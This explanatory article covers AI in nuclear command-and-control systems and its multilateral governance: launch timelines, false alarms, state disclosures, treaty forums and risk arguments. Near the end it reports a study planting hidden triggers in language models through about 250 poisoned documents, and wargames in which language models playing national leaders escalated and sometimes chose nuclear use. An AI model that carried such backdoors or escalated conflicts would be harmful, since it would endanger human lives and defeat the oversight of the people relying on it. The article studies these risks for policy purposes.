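# Multilateral governance of AI in nuclear weapon systems, and the role of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research

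## How nuclear command works and where AI enters it

Multilateral governance of artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear weapon systems is the effort by states to agree, mainly through the United Nations and the nuclear treaties, on what AI may do in the chain from a warning of attack to a nuclear launch. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never acknowledged its arsenal. All nine have shown interest in military AI, and no treaty governs its use in their nuclear forces. Diplomats who want rules have to rely on limited public information about secret systems. Some of this information reaches them through research bodies such as the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous UN institute based in Geneva.

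Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures and equipment used to warn of attack, inform a decision on nuclear use, and transmit and authenticate orders.

### The functions of NC3

Launching nuclear weapons in response to an attack takes six steps. Sensors detect a missile. Officers assess whether the signal is real and what the missile threatens. A leader decides what to do and turns the decision into an order. A communications network transmits the order in a form that crews can authenticate, and the crews carry it out.

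The Pentagon divides the work differently, because most of it happens in peacetime. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the Pentagon's five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction (carrying out orders to fire, stop or disable weapons) and force management (training crews and keeping weapons ready). Planning shapes the decision long before any alarm, because a president under time pressure would choose from options that staff officers wrote in advance.

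The American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system is the best documented. Cortino and Murphy count more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts on the ground and in aircraft, undersea cables, and radios and receivers aboard bombers and submarines. The system must meet a requirement that US officers call "always/never": a valid presidential order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off without one. Meeting either demand makes the other harder to meet. Much of the equipment is old, with the last significant upgrade in the 1980s, and replacing it creates an opening for new software. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 through 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

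Nuclear command systems differ between states. Russia, like the United States, runs a vast network from the Cold War under a single decision-maker (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*). China has a simpler system and little legacy hardware to refit, so it can adopt new technology faster. India and Pakistan put authority in collective bodies under their prime ministers and keep their command hubs close to the political centre, which raises the worry that one failure could disable the whole system.

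Saltini and colleagues also describe entanglement, in which many of the same satellites, command posts and data systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A state that attacks a satellite to blind an enemy's conventional army may therefore blind part of the enemy's nuclear warning system too. Similarly, an AI program that a military buys for conventional operations can end up informing nuclear decisions without anyone having chosen to put AI into NC3. A rule that covers only equipment labelled as nuclear would not cover that program.

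### One launch decision, minute by minute

If Russia fired land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at missile silos in the United States, their flight time would be less than thirty minutes, according to Cortino and Murphy. The Pentagon publishes no timetable for what would happen in that time. The usual reconstruction draws on former officers, above all Bruce Blair, who served in a Minuteman launch crew and later studied command systems, so its timings are estimates.

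Within the first few minutes, infrared sensors on satellites detect the heat of the rising missiles. Operators at a ground station send a report to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian organisation that validates warnings of attack on the continent. According to Blair, NORAD's crew has about three minutes to make an initial judgement on whether the attack is real. Later, midway through the missiles' flight, ground-based radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain begin to track them.

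If the alarm stands, the president joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer* on command of nuclear forces, 2021). Only the president has the authority to order nuclear use. Advisers may counsel against it, but if the president gives the order, they must transmit and implement it (*Defense Primer*, 2024). Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

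A command post then sends the order as an Emergency Action Message to silos, bombers and submarines. Blair estimated that silo-based missiles could launch within a minute or two of the message arriving and submarine-launched missiles within about fifteen minutes, and neither can be recalled after launch.

If a missile's flight lasts under thirty minutes, detection, assessment, the briefing, transmission and firing leave about ten minutes for the decision, and often less. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast leaves almost no time, since published estimates commonly put its flight at ten to fifteen minutes. The shortest estimates assume that the submarine is close to its target and the missile flies on a low trajectory. Hypersonic glide missiles, such as Russia's Avangard, manoeuvre in flight and are harder for existing sensors to track.

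### Launch on warning and the second sensor

The short time for decisions matters most to a state that practises launch on warning, which means it is ready to fire its missiles once sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Silos are at known locations, so a first strike could destroy many of the missiles inside. A state that plans to retaliate with those missiles therefore has to launch them while the attacking missiles are still in flight. Critics answer that submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours or days later, when there is no doubt about what has happened.

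US guidance issued in 2013 directed the Pentagon to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans but keep the ability to do it. Russia's published doctrine lists reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against its territory among the conditions for nuclear use. The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese military power describe China as moving towards a similar posture, called "early warning counterstrike".

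The main technical protection against a false alarm is to require confirmation from two kinds of sensor, a practice US officers call dual phenomenology. The Congressional Research Service quotes the official definition, "two independent information sources using different physical principles", with radar and infrared satellites as the example. Sunlight on a cloud can trigger a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. If the two systems' errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong at once is the product of their separate chances, so two sensors that each gave a false alarm in one hour out of a thousand would both do so in the same hour only once in a million hours.

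That arithmetic assumes that the sensors err independently. Checking one against the other also takes time, since the satellite reports first and the radar has to wait for the missile to come into view. The arithmetic covers only errors in the sensors. If one program combines both streams of data, an error in that program reaches the officers who rely on the combined picture, however independent the sensors are.

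*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines the 2011 rules for missile warning at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute obtained a redacted copy of the rules under the Freedom of Information Act, and newer rules may have replaced them. STRATCOM split warning into detection (picking out a launch from background noise such as aurora or solar glare), discrimination (deciding whether the launch threatens anything that matters) and notification (telling the command centres). Operators can adjust the balance between missing real events and reporting false ones, but STRATCOM conceded in the instruction that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

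The balance between speed and certainty is a policy choice, and the United States has set it differently for two kinds of attack. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders adopted a standard called assured warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports. For a strategic attack on North America, the standard is unambiguous warning. Hayes points out that both rely on the same satellites and ground stations, so a single fault could affect both at once. Human checks can also be relaxed in a crisis, when the site commander may let an operator in the regional system release a missile report with one action instead of the two required in peacetime.

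### The Petrov alarm and the Perimeter system

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the control centre near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he was right. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

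Those facts rest on good evidence, including Petrov's own interviews and the published recollections of Yuri Votintsev, the general who had commanded the Soviet missile-warning forces. Petrov explained that an attack with five missiles made no sense to him, that he did not trust such a new system, and that ground radars had shown nothing. The second sensor therefore mattered, but so did a good deal of knowledge that no sensor supplied. The popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war remains conjecture. Russia's mission to the UN stated in 2006 that no single officer's report could have started a launch, because the leadership required confirmation from several sources. Nobody can know what Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported the alarm as genuine.

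Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, is the standard example of automation in nuclear command. The Soviet Union built it so that it could still retaliate after an attack had killed its leadership. In 2011, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter was on duty. It is also well established that the system uses command rockets, which broadcast launch orders by radio in flight to the missiles that survive. The United States had a comparable device, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which Cortino and Murphy date to 1961.

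No Russian official has published Perimeter's design, so public knowledge of how much of it runs without people rests on reports. Valery Yarynich, a retired officer of the rocket forces, and others who had worked on Soviet command systems said that leaders would first switch the system on in a crisis. It would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and test whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority would pass to a small crew in a buried bunker, who would decide whether to fire the command rockets. The journalist David Hoffman reported in his history *The Dead Hand* that designers had considered a fully automatic version but the Soviet leadership had rejected it. Outsiders cannot tell what the system does today.

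### Rules, learned models and language models

The logic that Yarynich described is a set of conditions that engineers wrote, and it needs no AI in the modern sense. People now use "AI" for three kinds of software that behave very differently. A diplomatic text that does not distinguish between them may forbid what states have done for decades or fail to cover what is new.

**Rule-based automation** follows if/then rules written by programmers, so the same input always gives the same output, and an engineer can trace a mistake to a rule. In a 2024 background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh writes that both superpowers built such software into NC3 during the Cold War. It identifies launches and calculates trajectories before people validate the results. It also helps to transmit launch orders and to target and guide missiles. However,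 it can handle only situations that someone foresaw.

**Machine learning** algorithms find statistical patterns in large sets of data and store them as numerical parameters, which the finished model then applies to new data. Deep learning does this with many-layered neural networks and has brought the largest gains in recognising images, speech and signals. In NC3, machine learning applies chiefly to detection and assessment, such as finding mobile launchers in satellite pictures, spotting anomalies in warning data and merging reports from many sensors. It can also predict when equipment will fail, which is part of force management. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites Pathfinder, a NORAD project that combines data from more than 300 military, civil and commercial sensors into one picture. Because nobody writes the rules of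 such a model, its operators often cannot say why it produced a given output.

**Large language models**, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are machine-learning models trained on enormous amounts of text. A single general-purpose model can summarise intelligence, translate, write computer code or draft a plan, and developers can adapt it to a specialised field with comparatively little extra data. In nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), these models fit most naturally into planning and decision support, meaning software that gathers, filters or interprets information, or proposes options, for a human decision-maker. They can also produce fluent but false statements. Developers now combine them with other tools to build "agents" that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, which makes it harder to separate analysing a situation from acting on it.

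Saltini and colleagues expect, based on official documents, that AI will enter warning and decision support first, followed by targeting. Chernavskikh is more cautious because old equipment is hard to connect to new models and there have been very few nuclear crises to train a model on. Some of the specialists he cites expect states to keep using rule-based software in the nuclear domain because a failure there would be so grave. These forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because decision support can change a great deal through software that sits outside the certified core of NC3 and supplies information to the people inside it. Whether this change would make war more or less likely is a separate dispute.

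### What the nine states have disclosed

Official disclosure is scarce and very uneven. Most of the entries below rely on Chernavskikh's survey, which covers the period up to September 2024. Much of the survey's evidence concerns military AI in general.

| State | Official statements and known programmes | Only reported, or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| United States | STRATCOM plans AI for data processing and decision support, with a human "in the loop"; the nuclear-capable B-21 bomber can fly with or without a crew | Whether any language model operates inside NC3 |
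| Russia | President Putin said in February 2024 that Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, had almost finished testing | AI control for the S-500 air-defence system (reported); software in missile warning; the present state of Perimeter |
| China | The armed forces have declared "intelligentization" a goal | A language model in combat simulations (reported); any use in NC3 |
| France | A state research agency and the company Thales are developing language models for military intelligence and command | Any use in nuclear forces |
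| United Kingdom | The Ministry of Defence is exploring generative AI for training and language models for cyber defence | Any use in nuclear forces |
| India | Plans for 50 surveillance satellites with AI; research on deep learning in radar | Any link to nuclear command |
| Pakistan | The air force has its own AI research centre | Whether its work concerns nuclear-capable aircraft |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un has called for AI in underwater vehicles, including nuclear torpedoes | Whether any such system works |
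| Israel | Conventional forces use AI to process battlefield data | Everything about nuclear forces |

The United States has become more explicit about using AI in nuclear command. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI, as Mishra and Reiner note, and referred only to new technologies for displaying and analysing information. In the 2022 review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a presidential decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. By 2025 STRATCOM had told Congress that it would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that it needed data scientists to bring them into the nuclear architecture. Under a statute for fiscal year 2025, AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires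 positive human action. Governments differ on what a human in the loop has to do to count as being in control.

Even the United States has made little public beyond general principles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a workshop of thirty specialists, some of them from government, who knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to put AI into NC3. They said early warning already uses rule-based software, thought the military was probably exploring machine learning, and could not tell whether it was considering generative AI.

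Saltini and colleagues go further and say it is highly likely that cutting-edge AI is being integrated. Part of their evidence is that the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons establishment. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would use its models, and Anthropic has worked with the government to assess what its models can do in the nuclear domain. This is weak evidence about NC3, because the laboratories do research on warheads and nuclear security and do not run the warning network or carry orders. STRATCOM's own statements are better evidence, though they express intent.

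Chernavskikh cites researchers at Russia's Ministry of Defence who regarded the opacity and fragility of models at the time as a major constraint on AI in the Strategic Rocket Forces, and Chinese defence experts who saw untrustworthy AI as an obstacle for their military. These writings do not bind either government, and models have improved greatly since. But they suggest that rivals worry about some of the same failures, which gives diplomats a starting point.

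### Instruments and forums

States that want to limit or explain their use of AI have four kinds of instrument:

- A political commitment is a public promise that is not legally binding, for example to leave the decision on nuclear use to people.
- A confidence-building measure is an agreed exchange of information, contact or restraint that lowers the risk of misreading another state without limiting its weapons.
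- A verified agreement joins an obligation to agreed means of collecting and assessing evidence that the other side is keeping it.
- Shared research gives officials from rival states common terms and findings, whether or not they go on to agree on rules.

The forums differ mainly in who belongs to them and who can block a result. The First Committee of the UN General Assembly deals with disarmament and international security, and every UN member has a vote in it. A majority can pass a resolution over the objections of the nuclear-armed states, but the resolution does not bind them. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which was set up to negotiate treaties, has 65 members, including all nine nuclear-armed states. It works by consensus and has not produced a treaty since the nuclear test-ban talks of 1996.

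The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Its members meet in periodic review conferences. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans the weapons for its members, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The five nuclear-weapon states, or P5, also hold talks among themselves on doctrine and risk reduction. Those talks exclude India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, the other four nuclear-armed states, which a general rule on AI would also have to cover.

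Most of the bilateral arms control that once accompanied these forums has ended. New START, the last treaty limiting the strategic nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections, notifications and data exchanges, although Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The two countries now have no inspection arrangement in force for their strategic weapons to which they could add a rule about software.

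## Does AI make nuclear war more likely? The arguments and the evidence

Calls for rules on AI in nuclear forces usually start from the claim that AI makes nuclear war more likely. Nobody can test that claim directly, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and governments keep most near misses secret. The evidence comes instead from reasoning about how warning and retaliation work, from accidents with older automation, from experiments on people who rely on machines, and from games in which language models play national leaders.

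AI's effect on nuclear risk depends largely on what it is used for. In February 2026 more than sixty specialists from government, industry and research met in Washington to discuss the subject. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they did not agree on whether AI would make the nuclear domain safer. They saw weapons research as one of the less risky uses and decision support as a potentially extreme risk. By contrast, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, rates both decision support and more reliable communications as relatively low in risk and likely to be stabilising. It rates automated retaliation as highly risky.

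### Less time to decide

Leaders are more likely to mistake a false warning for a real one if they have little time to check it. AI speeds up detection, analysis and planning, and if one side acts faster, the other has to keep up. Critics therefore conclude that AI will leave both sides less time for human judgement. Kimball (2026) makes this argument in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, written for the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group. He adds that algorithms may give commanders under pressure a list of options that leaves out more creative choices.

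But faster analysis can also give a leader more time. AI does not change how fast a ballistic missile flies, so if software cuts the assessment of a launch from five minutes to two, the leader gains three minutes. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this possible benefit in their SIPRI report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*. Military plans determine whether the extra minutes go to deliberation. A president might use them to wait for radar data, or might skip the wait and fire sooner for fear of a faster enemy.

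Reviewing extra material can also use up the extra minutes. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis, speed up escalation and amplify blind spots in human thinking. Austin Long, a former strategic-stability official on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, sees many good uses for AI but shares part of this concern. In a paper for the Washington meeting, he warned that software that rapidly produces new attack options could cause problems for whoever has to choose among them.

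The argument about speed is stronger for the hours and days before a launch than for the minutes after one. A panellist at the meeting pointed out that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomats working through human channels move more slowly and with more restraint. Software that lets each side respond immediately to the other's moves would remove that delay. Time pressure may be a cause of automation as well as a result. Tong Zhao, a nuclear-policy scholar quoted in Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, expects extremely short timelines to give military planners stronger incentives to rely on AI.

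### False alarms and missed attacks

Operators of a warning system have to trade false alarms against missed attacks, but better software could in principle reduce both. Long argues that AI could do this for missile warning by comparing infrared and radar data with records of earlier launches and quickly adding intelligence on an enemy's readiness or submarine patrols. He considers the risk of an AI false alarm modest compared with the risk in today's semi-automated system.

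Su and colleagues worry that greater reliance on AI could increase both kinds of error, especially if the software is immature or poorly tested. They also say that fear of missing a stealthy, precise attack may drive states to automate faster and more widely.

A calculation with invented figures shows why false alarms matter so much. Suppose the chance of a real attack in any hour is 1 in 1,000,000, and a warning system detects 99% of real attacks but gives one false alarm every 100,000 hours, or about every eleven years. Over 100 million hours, there would be 100 real attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them and give about 1,000 false alarms. About 9% of its alarms (99 of 1,099) would therefore be real.

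The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the chance of an attack in a given hour (the prior), *d* the share of attacks that the system detects and *f* the chance of a false alarm in an hour without an attack, then:

chance that an alarm is true = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

| Illustrative case | True alarms per 100 million hours | False alarms per 100 million hours | Chance that an alarm is true |
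|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period, as above | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Detection rises to 99.9% | 99.9 | 1,000 | 9% |
| False alarms fall by half | 99 | 500 | 17% |
| Crisis: chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 per hour | 99,000 | 1,000 | 99% |
| The same crisis, with 100 times as many false alarms | 99,000 | 100,000 | 50% |

Halving the false alarms helps, but most alarms in a quiet period would still be false. The largest change in the table comes from the prior, which no sensor measures. Leaders estimate it from intelligence, politics and fear. If they mistake the quiet period in the first row for the crisis in the fourth, they will be 99% sure that an alarm is true when the actual chance is 9%.

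This complicates Long's proposal to feed intelligence on enemy readiness into the warning software. The same reports may already have convinced the leaders that an attack is likely. If the software then raises its estimate because of those reports, the leaders may treat its output as fresh evidence and count the reports twice.

The table covers a single system, without the second sensor that militaries use for confirmation. If two independent sensors are each wrong in 1 hour out of 100,000, both are wrong in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years. Suppose one AI program processes the data from both sensors, fails in 1 hour out of 1,000,000, and makes both appear to report an attack when it fails. Although the program fails a tenth as often as either sensor, it is 10,000 times as likely to cause a joint false alarm as the two sensors are by chance. In the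 quiet period, adding the program lowers the probability that a joint alarm is true from 99.99% to about 49%.

Designers could keep the sensors partly independent by running separate software on each and showing officers both results. Two models trained on the same data might still make the same mistakes. Requiring agreement also means missing more attacks, since two sensors that each detect 99% of attacks both detect only 98% of them.

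It is also hard to prove that a program fails so rarely. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per million hours, an engineer would need about three million hours of testing without a failure, or some 340 years on a single machine. Simulated tests run faster, but they cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

### Scarce and corrupted data

There have been so few nuclear crises that a model may face a situation unlike anything in its training data and give a confident wrong answer. Su and colleagues describe this as a common concern among specialists.

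The concern applies to some tasks much more than to others. Militaries have plenty of data for recognising a rocket's heat, from decades of missile tests and space launches. They have none on what a full nuclear attack looks like to their sensors, and little on how an enemy leader behaves when he fears one. Many of the benefits Long describes come from tasks with plenty of data. For example, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already uses machine learning for the first pass through satellite images. Long believes this has caused no dangerous results so far and may help prevent errors like the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

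According to Su and colleagues, the shortage of crisis data pushes developers towards large language models. These models have been trained on a great deal of writing about crises, including histories, doctrine and fiction. They can draw on this writing, but it does not replace a record of what happened when leaders tried different choices. Participants in the Washington meeting called current models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, which makes them hard to certify for general use.

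An enemy could also poison the training data by planting false examples that make the finished model err in a way the attacker wants. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to build a hidden trigger into language models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. Still, the result gives less reason to expect that a huge training set will dilute an attack enough to make it harmless.

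Poisoning a nuclear warning system would be much harder, because the attacker would need access to classified data or to a supplier. A nuclear-armed enemy has little reason to trigger a false alarm, since its opponent might fire back. It has more reason to hide a real attack or to spread doubt about the whole system. A terrorist group might prefer the false alarm. AI can also help the defenders, and the Federation of American Scientists lists finding cyber vulnerabilities among the lower-risk uses.

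Even an uncorrupted model may be unhelpful if its users cannot tell why it gave an answer. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar cited by Su and colleagues, argues that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and make people doubt its output in an emergency. Stanislav Petrov's distrust of a new system was fortunate in 1983 because the warning was false, but such distrust would be dangerous during a real attack.

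### Do people defer to the machine?

Governments often answer worries about AI by pointing out that a person will make the final decision. That person protects against error only if they notice bad advice and are willing to reject it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or other evidence should raise doubts. Su and colleagues fear that operators will come to mistake a program's suggestions for their own judgement.

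Experiments in other high-stakes work show that the problem is real. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes an experiment with 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed that it was running normally. Many later remembered other signs of a fire that had never appeared.

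The form of the advice also matters. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had volunteers match weapons to targets using software that was sometimes wrong. The software's mistakes harmed the volunteers' decisions more when it recommended a choice than when it only organised the information.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Training might therefore help, though a short introductory course could conceivably increase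 the bias.

Pilots and members of the public are imperfect stand-ins for officers in a warning centre. The closest military evidence comes from an accident in March 2003, when a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Iraqi border and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and British investigators found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later observed that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software.

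A nuclear decision would involve more people and far greater stakes, which should make officers more careful. But they would have no experience of a real attack to judge the machine against. The published experiments described here cannot show which effect is stronger, because none tested warning crews or heads of state.

US presidents already have a decision aid, a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions known as the Black Book. Long considers how risk could grow if it were computerized. Putting the same pages on a tablet would change little. The tablet might then link to databases, predict what the president wanted to know, and finally recommend courses of action with their advantages and drawbacks. Long thinks each step could be reasonable on its own but probably adds risk. The experiment by Rovira and colleagues suggests that the last step, from information to recommendation,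 deserves the most caution.

### Threats to a state's ability to retaliate

AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if it is not used in any nuclear command system. Deterrence depends on a state's ability to retaliate after a first strike, which requires missiles that an enemy cannot find. AI may help an enemy find mobile launchers and submarines, which conventional or cyber weapons might then disable. A state that fears this outcome might prepare to launch on warning, give local commanders authority to launch, or build more weapons. Each response adds to the danger of an accidental launch or an arms race.

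A hypothetical calculation shows why modest technical gains can cause alarm. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, ten survive on average and the chance that none survives is about 1 in 38,000. If the chance of destroying each launcher rises to 99%, one survives on average and the chance that none survives is about 37%. In a real attack the chances would not be independent, since one tracking mistake could spare many launchers and one successful cyberattack could disable many.

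It is uncertain whether AI can reliably track mobile missile launchers and submarines. Finding a launcher once is easier than following it continuously, and following a missile submarine in the open ocean is harder still. Defenders can also use AI, for example to plan movements and decoys. Sophisticated institutions still take the threat seriously. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that argued for road-mobile US missiles partly because AI, quantum technology and better sensors might expose submarines. They also cite researchers at Tsinghua University who described Chinese and Russian worries that the United States would learn to track mobile launchers. The argument can hold even if the technology falls short, because it requires only that leaders believe their forces are vulnerable.

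Two attacks in 2025 showed how non-nuclear weapons can affect nuclear forces. In one, during the May 2025 conflict, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike hit the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Kimball cites the attack as an example of autonomous weapons used against nuclear-related infrastructure, which goes somewhat further than the evidence. The target was an air base, and the claim that AI guided the missiles, which Su and colleagues repeat, comes from a commentary by a Pakistani think tank. A missile that fast, aimed at that site, would have been dangerous with or without AI.

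The following month Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked several Russian air bases with more than a hundred small drones and damaged bombers of types that can carry nuclear missiles. Ukraine's security service said that drones that lost their signal could use AI to continue. Neither attack led to nuclear use. Two cases are too few to show that the next one would end the same way, but they are evidence against the claim that such attacks automatically lead to nuclear war.

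*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame with 580 players that tested how people respond to cyber threats. Some teams had a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system, some had a vulnerability in their own, and some had both or neither. Fear of a vulnerability did not push players to use nuclear weapons first, but it did encourage them to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it. Players who trusted their own cyber weapon posed the greater danger, because they attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

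Long sees a similar temptation for a leader who fears a decapitating strike and trusts neither his successors nor his officers. Automated retaliation might also appeal to such a leader by making his nuclear threats more credible. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports survey experiments in which British members of parliament and the British public found nuclear threats backed by automated launch systems more credible than other threats.

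AI could ease some of this pressure by making communications more resilient. If an attack cut some links, software could reroute launch orders over landlines and radio. A leader who trusts that an order will get through later has less reason to send it early. Long considers this one of the less risky uses of AI involving launch orders, provided that AI manages only the connections and does not redesign the attack. He is even more confident about using AI for maintenance, logistics and updating cryptographic keys.

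### Language models in simulated crises

The most widely reported evidence comes from games in which language models play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was the first prominent study. Eight copies of the same model each played a fictional country. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most erratic. These models are now outdated, but the study set the pattern for later work.

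In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave national-security experts and language models the same crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on much of the overall approach, but they could be more aggressive and were sensitive to changes in the scenario.

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a larger test of newer models, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and secretly chose one of thirty actions, which ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear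 war.

Reports of the study highlighted a figure of 95% but disagreed about what it measured. In King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), it refers to threats. Jacobs describes it as the share of games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, describe it as the share in which at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling.

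The confusion starts in Payne's paper, which uses the same figure, 95% (20 of 21 games), for two different things. In one passage it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. At least one side did so in every game. In another passage it is the share with "tactical nuclear use", which Payne defines as any action at level 450 or higher on his scale. But levels 850 and 950 are threats in which no weapon is fired, so 95% is an upper limit on the share of games with actual nuclear use. Payne himself wrote on his blog that use was "near-universal", according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

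All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that a random accident built into the game escalated to all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Payne for not always making this distinction. It also notes that the games ended immediately, so they did not show how the players would have reacted to learning of the mistake. Payne reports accidents in 86% of games, but Jacobs wrongly presents these as the models' own choices.

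The rules also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive its action was, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. This matters for Payne's finding that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, because conceding usually meant losing territory, and the score counted territory rather than lives. Some prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

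The rules cannot fully explain the results, because the models behaved differently under the same rules. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached level 450 in only 17% of cases and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of matches. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be restrained in another. He concedes that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also had more desperate stories. Under either explanation, anyone who wants to use such a model in a crisis has reason to test it under realistic time pressure.

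Researchers do not yet agree on why models escalate. Zhao suggests that models may not understand stakes as humans do. Payne suggests that they may lack human fear, or that their training may include much Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his games in English, and suggests that prompts in Japanese might bring out associations that favour restraint. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* they treat the cause as an open question.

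None of these games resembles a real nuclear command system. The models received short written briefings, with no sensor data to check and no officers to argue with. They played heads of state, a role that, as Payne says, nobody proposes to give them. Militaries may also use specialised models that behave differently from commercial ones. Twenty-one games are too few to estimate how often anything would happen in a real crisis, and no humans played under the same rules for comparison.

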